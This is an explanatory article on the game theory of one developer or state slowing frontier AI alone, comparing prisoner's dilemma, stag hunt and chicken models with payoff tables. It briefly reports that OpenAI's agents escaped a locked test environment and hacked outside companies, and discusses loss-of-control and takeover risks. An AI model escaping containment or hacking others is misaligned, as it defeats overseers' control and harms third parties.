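# Unilateral restraint in the development of advanced AI: what game theory says about holding back alone

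## What does it mean to hold back alone, and why is it said to be futile?

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence means that a company or state slows, pauses or limits its development of advanced systems without a prior agreement that its rivals will do the same. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international tools for slowing everybody, rather than asking their own employers to stop, because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

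If one of those companies stopped training its next model tomorrow, critics expect that a rival would build much the same system anyway. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the worry that the company could lose years of work and its place at the frontier (the most capable AI system in existence at a given time) without making the world any safer. People make the same argument about states, usually with the United States as the one holding back and China as the rival. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab could start at once but "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, since it would change who the front-runner is and little else. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2026 that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US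 should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues instead for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the pause is serious, and then negotiating. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

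### Forms of restraint

Holding back is a matter of degree. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing at full speed). Real measures also differ in which part of AI development they affect.

A pause in training stops the computation that produces a new model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had to pause its own training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Anthropic put off training its next model later that year. Slower development continues the work with less computing power, fewer researchers or fixed waits between models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing, which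 means developing only as fast as safety work and institutions can keep up, "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argued for slowing down.

A company that delays release finishes the model but keeps it from the public. This limits what outsiders can do with the model, but it need not slow development, because the company's engineers can still use the model to build its successor. By May 2026, for example, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

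A national rule binds every developer in the country. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. If one country made this law, its companies would all slow down together, but the country itself would be holding back alone unless other governments passed the same rule.

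An agreed pause may be no stricter than any of these, but each side holds back on condition that the other does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a deal between the United States and China to restrict the size of new training runs, which could mean anything from a mild slowdown to a complete stop. Anthropic says a pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped, with terms that settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company also says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is an offer to join an agreement, and it restrains nobody until others accept it. In the United States, an agreement among companies also carries a legal risk. Felstead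 (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from coordinating on safety even when the public would benefit. A company that slows down on its own has made no deal with competitors for regulators to examine.

Escalation means answering a rival by developing faster, or by acting to damage, block or threaten the rival's programme. One plan can contain both restraint and escalation. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argued for a slowdown at home and also asked Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The slowdown is restraint, but the chip ban is escalation by this definition, whatever its supporters intend, because it works by blocking the rival's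 programme.

### The payoff table

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest model of the dispute, two players each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or to race. The table gives the developer's payoff in each of the four outcomes, using the letters from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

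| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | Both hold back: R ("reward") | Hold back alone: S ("sucker") |
| **Developer races** | Race alone: T ("temptation") | Both race: P ("punishment") |

A payoff measures how much the developer values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including money, security and the chance of a disaster. The rival has its own table, and the numbers in it may differ.

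The encyclopedia's example of a small trade illustrates the letters. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each has 2, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If Bill keeps his cap while Rose hands hers over, he has both, worth 3, and she has nothing.

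A best reply is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. If Rose gives up her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it up. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it up. Keeping is therefore his best reply to anything she does, and the same is true for her. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to keep their caps, although both would rather have swapped. This game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. In the AI version, racing is each side's best reply to anything its rival does, though both would rather both held back than both raced.

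Suppose Bill and Rose are friends, and the shame of taking the other's cap and giving nothing back lowers T from 3 to 1.5 for each of them. The other payoffs stay the same. If Rose hands over her cap, Bill now does better to hand over his, by 2 to 1.5. If she keeps hers, he still does better to keep his, by 1 to 0. Swapping and not swapping are now both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game. The first name comes from a fable drawn from Rousseau, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In this game, R is greater than both T and P, which are both greater than S. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

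A stag hunt can still end badly, because each player has to guess what the other will do. With these numbers, Bill should hand over his cap only if he thinks the chance that Rose will hand over hers is above two-thirds, so at even odds he should keep it. At exactly two-thirds, both choices bring him about 1.33 on average, since giving brings 2/3 × 2 and keeping brings 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.

Axios describes the AI labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Both points are also true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a developer would rather race while others hold back than hold back with them, that is, whether T is greater than R. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual label on this point.

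### Three claims against restraint

That post sums up the popular argument for racing as "if we don't build it, they will." The phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The most direct claim is that the rival's choice does not depend on the developer's. The rival then stays in the right-hand column of the table whatever the developer does, and the developer can only choose between P and S. Racing may be the rival's best reply to everything, or the rival may not be free to respond. *Who Can Say No?* stresses financial pressure, arguing that investors who have bet on speed will not let the companies slow down. By one estimate, Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Lifland's plan assumes that China's choice is not fixed in this way, or at least that the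 claim is worth testing. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* imagines how the world would react to a pause by Anthropic, and calls it "really far from obvious" that worse actors would simply move ahead.

When a rival will race regardless, restraint is a mistake only if P is better than S, meaning that a developer does better by racing too than by holding back alone. People who say "they will build it anyway" tend to take this for granted.

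The next claim is that neither side can believe the other's promises. A commitment problem arises when a promise would help both sides but fails because the other side knows the promiser will later gain by breaking it. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would profit from helping each other, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so they work alone and lose their harvests.

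Secrecy adds to the difficulty in AI development. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. This affects lone restraint as well as treaties, because rivals may doubt a developer's promise to stay stopped. Inspection can help. *Who Can Say No?* points to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open their missile sites to each other's inspectors, though Anthropic cautions that such arrangements took decades to build.

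Critics of regulation claim that a national rule only moves AI development abroad. The extra development that a restriction in one place causes elsewhere is called leakage. It occurs when a company moves a training run to a data centre abroad to escape a rule at home, or when a foreign competitor expands because the rule has sent it customers and staff. Training runs that foreign companies had already planned do not count. If a rule prevents ten runs at home and causes six more abroad, the leakage is six, whereas the critics' claim, taken literally, implies that it would be ten.

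This fits badly with the claim that the rival's choice does not depend on ours. A rival that is already going as fast as possible, whatever others do, cannot speed up because someone else has slowed down. A critic who holds both views must mean either that domestic developers will move abroad or that the rival could have been going faster all along.

A spillover is an effect of one party's development on others, whether harm, benefit or the spread of know-how. The spillover was harmful when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. It can also be beneficial, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that one country's safety research could make every country's practices safer. A state can therefore have good reason to worry about development abroad even if its own rules cause no leakage.

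### Companies and states

The players in these arguments are sometimes companies and sometimes states. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and the players in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) are governments. A result for one kind of player need not hold for the other, partly because their payoffs and powers differ. A company can disregard harm to the public that a government has to answer for. A state can also slow all its developers by law, whereas a company can slow only itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* draws on older work in international relations, which found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Those conditions fit two great powers better than a crowded market.

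The size of the lead also depends on whether the player is a company or a country. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped all progress for six weeks would give up nearly half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor, but the country's lead over China would hardly change as long as that competitor kept going. If every American company stopped for the same six weeks, their order would stay the same, and the country would give up between a ninth and a quarter of its lead.

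## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that a short lead in AI could settle the balance of power between the United States and China. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) would work like billions of automated scientists and engineers and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years routed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own people. He writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved fast enough.

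By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". A government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty, and would worry that the other side saw this too.

In a 2026 tweet that appears in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is no guide to the AI race. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and nobody fires first because the other side would fire back. Ash argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all human intellectual work) is the same action as "firing" it. If a rival builds AGI in secret and manages to control it, a country that held back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north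 of 50%".

Rivals may not learn to cooperate over time either. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) points out that countries tend to start cooperating on problems such as overfishing once the damage is obvious. It argues that with AGI, the visible damage and repeated dealings that lead rivals to cooperate would be missing or come too late, leaving "a permanent Prisoner's Dilemma".

### A model with four numbers

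Whether these arguments hold depends on how large the prize is compared with the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reduces the question to four numbers. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it first receives A, and the other receives B, what it gains from using the technology after the first country has built it.

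If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of being first, which is less than a half. Finally, if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the dangers of haste, such as new weapons in the wrong hands, loss of control of the AI, or a conflict between great powers. The average payoffs for a country are then:

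- both hold back: 0.5A + 0.5B
- race alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- hold back alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c
- both race: 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. A country that races against a cautious rival raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and a country benefits from racing alone only if this gain is greater than c.

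| Payoff to a country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Race alone (T) | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Hold back alone (S) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both race (P) | 5 | 3 |

When the harm from haste is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 6.6 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 3.4 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. When the harm is 3, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by matching its rival. If its rival holds back, a country gets 6 by holding back and 4.6 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 1.4 by holding back.

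In this model, racing is always the best reply to racing because the loss c is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer added to the danger, holding back alone might be the better choice.

In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold falls as c, the harm from haste, grows, so the two sides need less trust when the danger is greater. The threshold is 1.6/3, or about 53%, for c = 3 and 10% for c = 16.

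The value of x matters as much as the size of the prize. If acceleration barely improves a country's chances, for example when x is 0.45, the gain from racing alone falls to 0.4, and a cost of just 1 makes the game a stag hunt. With this A and B, the gain could not exceed 4 even if racing made first place almost certain.

### If holding back means that nobody builds it

In the RAND model, AGI arrives whatever the countries choose, so caution means a slower race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a stricter form of restraint, in which nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back. That outcome has a payoff of 0. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth −W. Whoever builds it first loses control with probability q, in which case both sides suffer a harm of D.

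A developer that races while its rival pauses gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. Its average payoff, (1 − q)W − qD, is above 0 only when q is below W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

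| Payoff to a developer, with W = 1 and D = 9 | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone (T) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Hold back alone (S) | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both race (P) | −0.45 | −1.8 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 5% and a stag hunt at 20%. The post also answers Ash's point about nuclear weapons by separating the decision to build an arsenal from the decision to use it, which Ash treats as one. Building can be a prisoner's dilemma. If a country loses 1 by building but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival, it does better to build whatever the rival does, although both countries end up in a standoff, each worse off by 1. In the post's example of using the arsenal, a country that strikes first loses 2 to retaliation, so it does better to refrain if the other side will. If the other side is going to strike anyway, striking first cuts the expected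 loss from 5 to 4. The decision to strike is therefore a stag hunt, and the post argues that the decision to build superintelligence resembles it.

Ash mainly fears losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly" (Grace, 2026), and a reader raised the same worry in reply. Everybody loses if a rival's AI is out of control, but the reader pointed out that if the AI does what the rival wants, the loser is at the winner's mercy.

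This fear affects the two models differently. In the RAND model, each country still has a 50% chance of coming second if both hold back, and racing alone reduces that chance. If B were −20 instead of 2, racing alone would gain 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again even with c = 3. (Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but the arithmetic is the same.) In the LessWrong model, neither side can lose if both hold back, so the threshold stays at 10% however bad losing would be. An agreement to go more slowly may therefore be more tempting to break than an agreement to stop.

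Fear of losing still matters in the LessWrong model because it makes pausing alone a worse outcome. If the risk of doom is 20%, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing to the rival were as bad as doom, that threshold would rise to 80%.

Some people think losing the race would be worse than mutual destruction. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued in January 2026 that states would fear losing their sovereignty more, so the threat of mutual destruction would no longer deter them. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

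### Objections to the 10% threshold

Readers of the post questioned whether doom is so much worse than winning is good. One commenter suggested that someone who counts the resources of the reachable universe as the prize could value winning more than they fear extinction, and that leaders might hope superintelligence would save them personally from ageing and death. If W is at least as large as D, racing alone would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%.

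There may also be no dilemma when the risk is low. Suppose a friendly rival's victory would do the loser no harm. With W = 1 and D = 9, two developers with an equal chance of winning would then both prefer racing to a joint pause as long as the risk was below about 5%. Game theorists call this deadlock, and the two sides would have nothing to negotiate about.

Aschenbrenner's essay suggests a more serious objection to the LessWrong model, which uses the same risk q whether one side builds or both do. A developer whose rival has paused has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expects the greatest danger in a tight race, and wants a large lead so that the leader can spend some of it on safety, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment. Suppose the risk is 12% in a close race and 5% for a developer working alone. If the model used 12% for both cases, the game would be a stag hunt.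 With the separate figures, racing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The threshold should therefore be compared with the risk to an unhurried developer, which general estimates of doom may overstate.

The post relies on such general estimates. It notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said it is probably not negligible. It concludes that cooperation with China should make sense given the lab leaders' own views of the risk. For Amodei and Musk, that follows if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A risk described only as "not zero" gives the conclusion little support unless the ratio is far higher.

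### Three dangers that come with the prize

People who favour racing often defend it by citing how much the winner would gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, even for the country that would win.

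The first danger is war. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. A nuclear power that expected this might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to military action. They see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the power and equipment it would need. Or the rival might not attack because it thinks it can still win the race.

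Aschenbrenner's plan has a problem if the rival stays peaceful only while the race is close, because a lead long enough for careful work could also be long enough to provoke an attack. He thinks that a lead of two years rather than two months could make all the difference to safety, but Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Theft also makes a long lead hard to keep. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could easily steal the secrets of American labs, and he wanted much tighter security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, found that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response he had expected.

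The second danger is loss of control. An AI able to overpower armies would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also think such an AI would be harder to control, because it would probably have to improve very suddenly to outclass every other country's army and AI. That would leave little time to develop new safety methods.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers may need the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, both as objects of study and as assistants, so slowing down would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability. They also argue that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a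 system fails one. Their first argument does not fully meet the objection, because a developer could in principle make up for the lost time by putting more people and computers on safety work. In a close race, though, it would have strong reasons to use them for speed instead.

The third danger is that the winner's own political system would not survive. Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier, and that a project run quickly and in secret would escape democratic oversight. Aschenbrenner hopes that America's constitutional checks would hold, and fears that a Chinese victory would make one party's rule permanent. This is a reason for America to race if China does, but a weaker one if China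 holds back, because nobody would have such an AI if America held back too.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt. They think inspections need not be perfect, because racing is so dangerous that moderate trust would be enough. In their example of how a race could still start, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so building seems less risky, and it builds. Inspections that reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision.

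Much of this depends on states wanting only to survive. Such a state gains nothing by winning a race that nobody else has entered, so W is close to zero and almost any risk is too high. A government that wants wealth or dominance, or hopes to cure diseases sooner, has a larger W. Aschenbrenner also gives a security reason to want superintelligence even if China holds back. He thinks only American leadership could stop countries such as North Korea from using it to make weapons, much as American power supported the rules against the spread of nuclear arms.

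### Would the winner have a decisive advantage?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would bring total dominance. They picture AI progress as numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to expect one level at which an AI can dominate everyone below it, including a rival one level behind. But dominance may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Catching up is often cheaper than leading, because a follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model or steal the model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and holding off the best-equipped states would take level five. A state that still could not keep up might turn to sabotage or missiles.

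The strongest reply is that AI may soon do most AI research. Each system would then help to build a better one, and a lead of weeks could grow into a wide gap before anyone could copy or steal the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but point out that a country gains an advantage only if it controls the AI. The faster the systems improve, the more likely it is that nobody controls them. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't remove it, because a government that is confident in its engineers could still expect to dominate.

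Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with four payoff tables, changing one payoff at a time. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Hold back alone (S) | Both race (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
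| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence bring further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, a state still loses nothing by racing, since it gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. Only the last row is a stag hunt. Its payoff of 5 depends on what the two sides gain by working together, for instance on safety research, so two countries that each slowed down without any contact would not obviously receive it. The second row may overstate the payoff from racing alone. It lowers the payoff when both race but leaves racing alone at 4, although a lone racer can also lose control.

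The two papers' arguments partly offset each other. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are greatest if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. If it does not, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, the prize is smaller, but a rival also has less reason to start a war over it. In the RAND model, halving both A − B and c leaves the type of game unchanged. Doubts about a decisive advantage therefore favour restraint only if they shrink the prize more than the danger.

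### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of these models can settle what kind of game the AI race is, because the answer depends on inputs that are beliefs. Abraham and colleagues describe theirs as perceived benefits and perceived risks. They cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, but that is a total for everyone, and A − B is only the part that depends on being first. That difference could be negative if the follower learns easily from the leader's mistakes. There is no record of past AGI races from which to estimate x, and a country that hurries might lose time to a public backlash after an accident. Estimates of q are personal judgements, and the ratio of D to W is a value judgement that no experiment could supply.

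The answer may also depend on whose payoffs go into the table. In an earlier essay for Time, Grace noted that it may not matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person sprinting can break the ice for all. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from a newsletter of the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, likewise argues that the usual case against a pause contains a hidden assumption about how bad losing control would be.

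Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which they acknowledge as a limit of their model. Dropping this assumption shows how fragile a stag hunt can be. Suppose that, in their model with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, one government thinks haste would lower its payoff by 3, while the other thinks it would lower its payoff by 1. The less worried government will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one would have held back with a partner it trusted, but if it knows what its rival believes, its best reply is to race too. By its own estimate, it then gets 3 instead of the 6 it would have got if both had held back.

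## When does it pay to stop even if the rival goes on?

In the RAND model, racing is the best reply to a racing rival, however great the danger. The cost of haste, c, lowers a country's payoff equally whether it joins the race or holds back alone, so c cancels when the country compares the two. Joining is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from a better chance of being first. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, as before, that gain is 1.6 when c is 3, and it would still be 1.6 if c were 3,000. The rival has already brought the danger, so the country can only change its own chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues also find, in the versions of their game that last many rounds, that a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

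People who favour restraint often argue that the danger is greater than governments think. In this model, convincing governments of that can make a joint slowdown stable, but it cannot give either country a reason to slow down alone. This result assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two, which critics of restraint rarely mention.

The payoffs in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lead to almost the same conclusion. A developer that holds back alone gets −(1 − q)W − qD, where q is the risk of doom and D is the harm from it. If it joins the race, it is equally likely to win or lose W, so W cancels out and it gets −qD. Joining therefore adds (1 − q)W, whatever the value of D. With W = 1, the gain is 0.8 at a 20% risk of doom and 0.01 at a 99% risk. The gain shrinks because winning brings no benefit if nobody controls the AI, but racing has the higher payoff until doom is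 certain, when the two choices are equal.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) derives a more general result. Any number of players decide how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser limits make a player's version stronger in the contest for a prize but could set off a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest limits anyone chooses. A player who is stricter than some rival can therefore relax to the rival's level at no extra risk. In the simplest case, a player with a technology of strength 5 beats a rival of strength 10 one time in three. If it matched the rival, it would win half the time.

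In Polborn's model, all players end up with the same limits, and having no limits at all is always an equilibrium. Equilibria with limits may also exist, but only if the player who most wants to win has no reason to exceed them. When a small technical edge is likely to decide the contest, even players who care little about winning and a great deal about surviving drop all limits.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

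Lone restraint fails in these models because it leaves the danger as it was. It can benefit a developer only if the developer's own racing would add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their model, and it is easy to add. If a second racer increases the harm from haste by d, a country facing a racing rival should hold back when d is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6 in the example. If the harm is 3 with one racer and 5 with two, joining the race leaves the country with 1, and staying out leaves it with 1.4. Because only the extra harm matters, a country that puts the harm at 1,000 with one racer and 1,001 with two should still join.

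The game changes again if the first racer adds little danger and the second adds a lot. Suppose the danger from haste lowers each country's payoff by 1 if one races and by 3 if both do. If its rival holds back, a country gets 6.6 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 3.4 by holding back. Each side therefore wants to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Because holding back is the best response to a rival that is certain to race, each side would like to be the one that is certain to race.

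The LessWrong model assumes that only the winner's AI matters. Its author agrees in a comment that stopping alone could be best across a range of high risks if the loser's AI could also cause doom. That range may be wide. If each racer independently loses control with probability q, and either failure is enough to doom everybody, stopping alone is better when q is above W/D. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is about 11%, just above the 10% at which a joint pause becomes stable. At q = 20%, a second racer raises the chance of doom from 20% to 36%.

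Those assumptions favor restraint. Two laboratories that use similar methods would probably fail for similar reasons, so a second attempt would add less risk than if the two could fail independently. The first AI to be finished might also prevent the other from being completed. A developer therefore needs some idea of how much risk its own project adds when the rival's project exists anyway, and estimates of the overall chance of doom don't measure that.

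The added risk may depend on who is ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger grows with the distance between the most capable AI and the level that safety research can handle. The leader adds to this distance whenever it advances faster than safety research, but the follower adds nothing until it catches up with the leader. If the follower races, the leader's best response can be to advance a set distance past the level that safety research can handle, then pause until safety research or the follower catches up. If the danger is great enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed.

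Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much danger a company would have to avert before slowing down was worth its while. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on more capable AI, and each company's research carries a third of the industry's risk. A company that delays by a month receives its profits later and has a smaller chance of winning the commercial prize. It accepts the delay only if the same delay by all N companies would reduce the total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least

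N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly rate at which the company discounts future profits, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves its odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. It would be 0.25% under a rule that slowed all three companies equally. The threshold is higher for a company that delays alone because that company removes only a third of the risk that a joint delay would remove, and gives its rivals a head start.

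Restraint is therefore possible in Gan's model, but a company acting alone demands 33 times as much safety for each month of restraint as the industry would under a common rule. The exact figure deserves little weight because Gan chose κ so that companies would spend half their computing power on research. The 8.3% therefore depends largely on an assumption about how hard they race.

### A leader's threshold and a follower's

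*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* offers the most detailed answer to the question of when a state should stop alone. Its two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and five quantities decide what they should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's head start. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins the race safely gets 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
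- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. Each gets −C, whoever built the AI.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight advantage settles the race.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that a winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a 15% risk that the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

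Racing also makes a state faster. The paper measures this boost as B = (1 − s)/σ, which is unrelated to the B in the RAND model. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With σ = 0.1, that is 50% when the states are level and 88% when the lead Δ is 0.2. If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, which is about 4.5 for σ = 0.1, so a racer that starts level with its rival wins 82% of the time.

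Let p be the chance that the rival wins when both states make the same choice. A state does better by pausing in these cases:

- against a pausing rival, if C is above W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1
- against a racing rival, if C is above sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1

The paper calls the first of these the cooperation threshold and the second the unilateral break threshold. Because p is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) for the leader and 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) for the follower, each has its own pair of thresholds. The table gives all four for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

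| A state should pause if C is above | Either state, Δ = 0 | Leader, Δ = 0.2 | Follower, Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| when its rival pauses | 1.6 | −0.4 (so always) | 3.6 |
| when its rival races | 8.9 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

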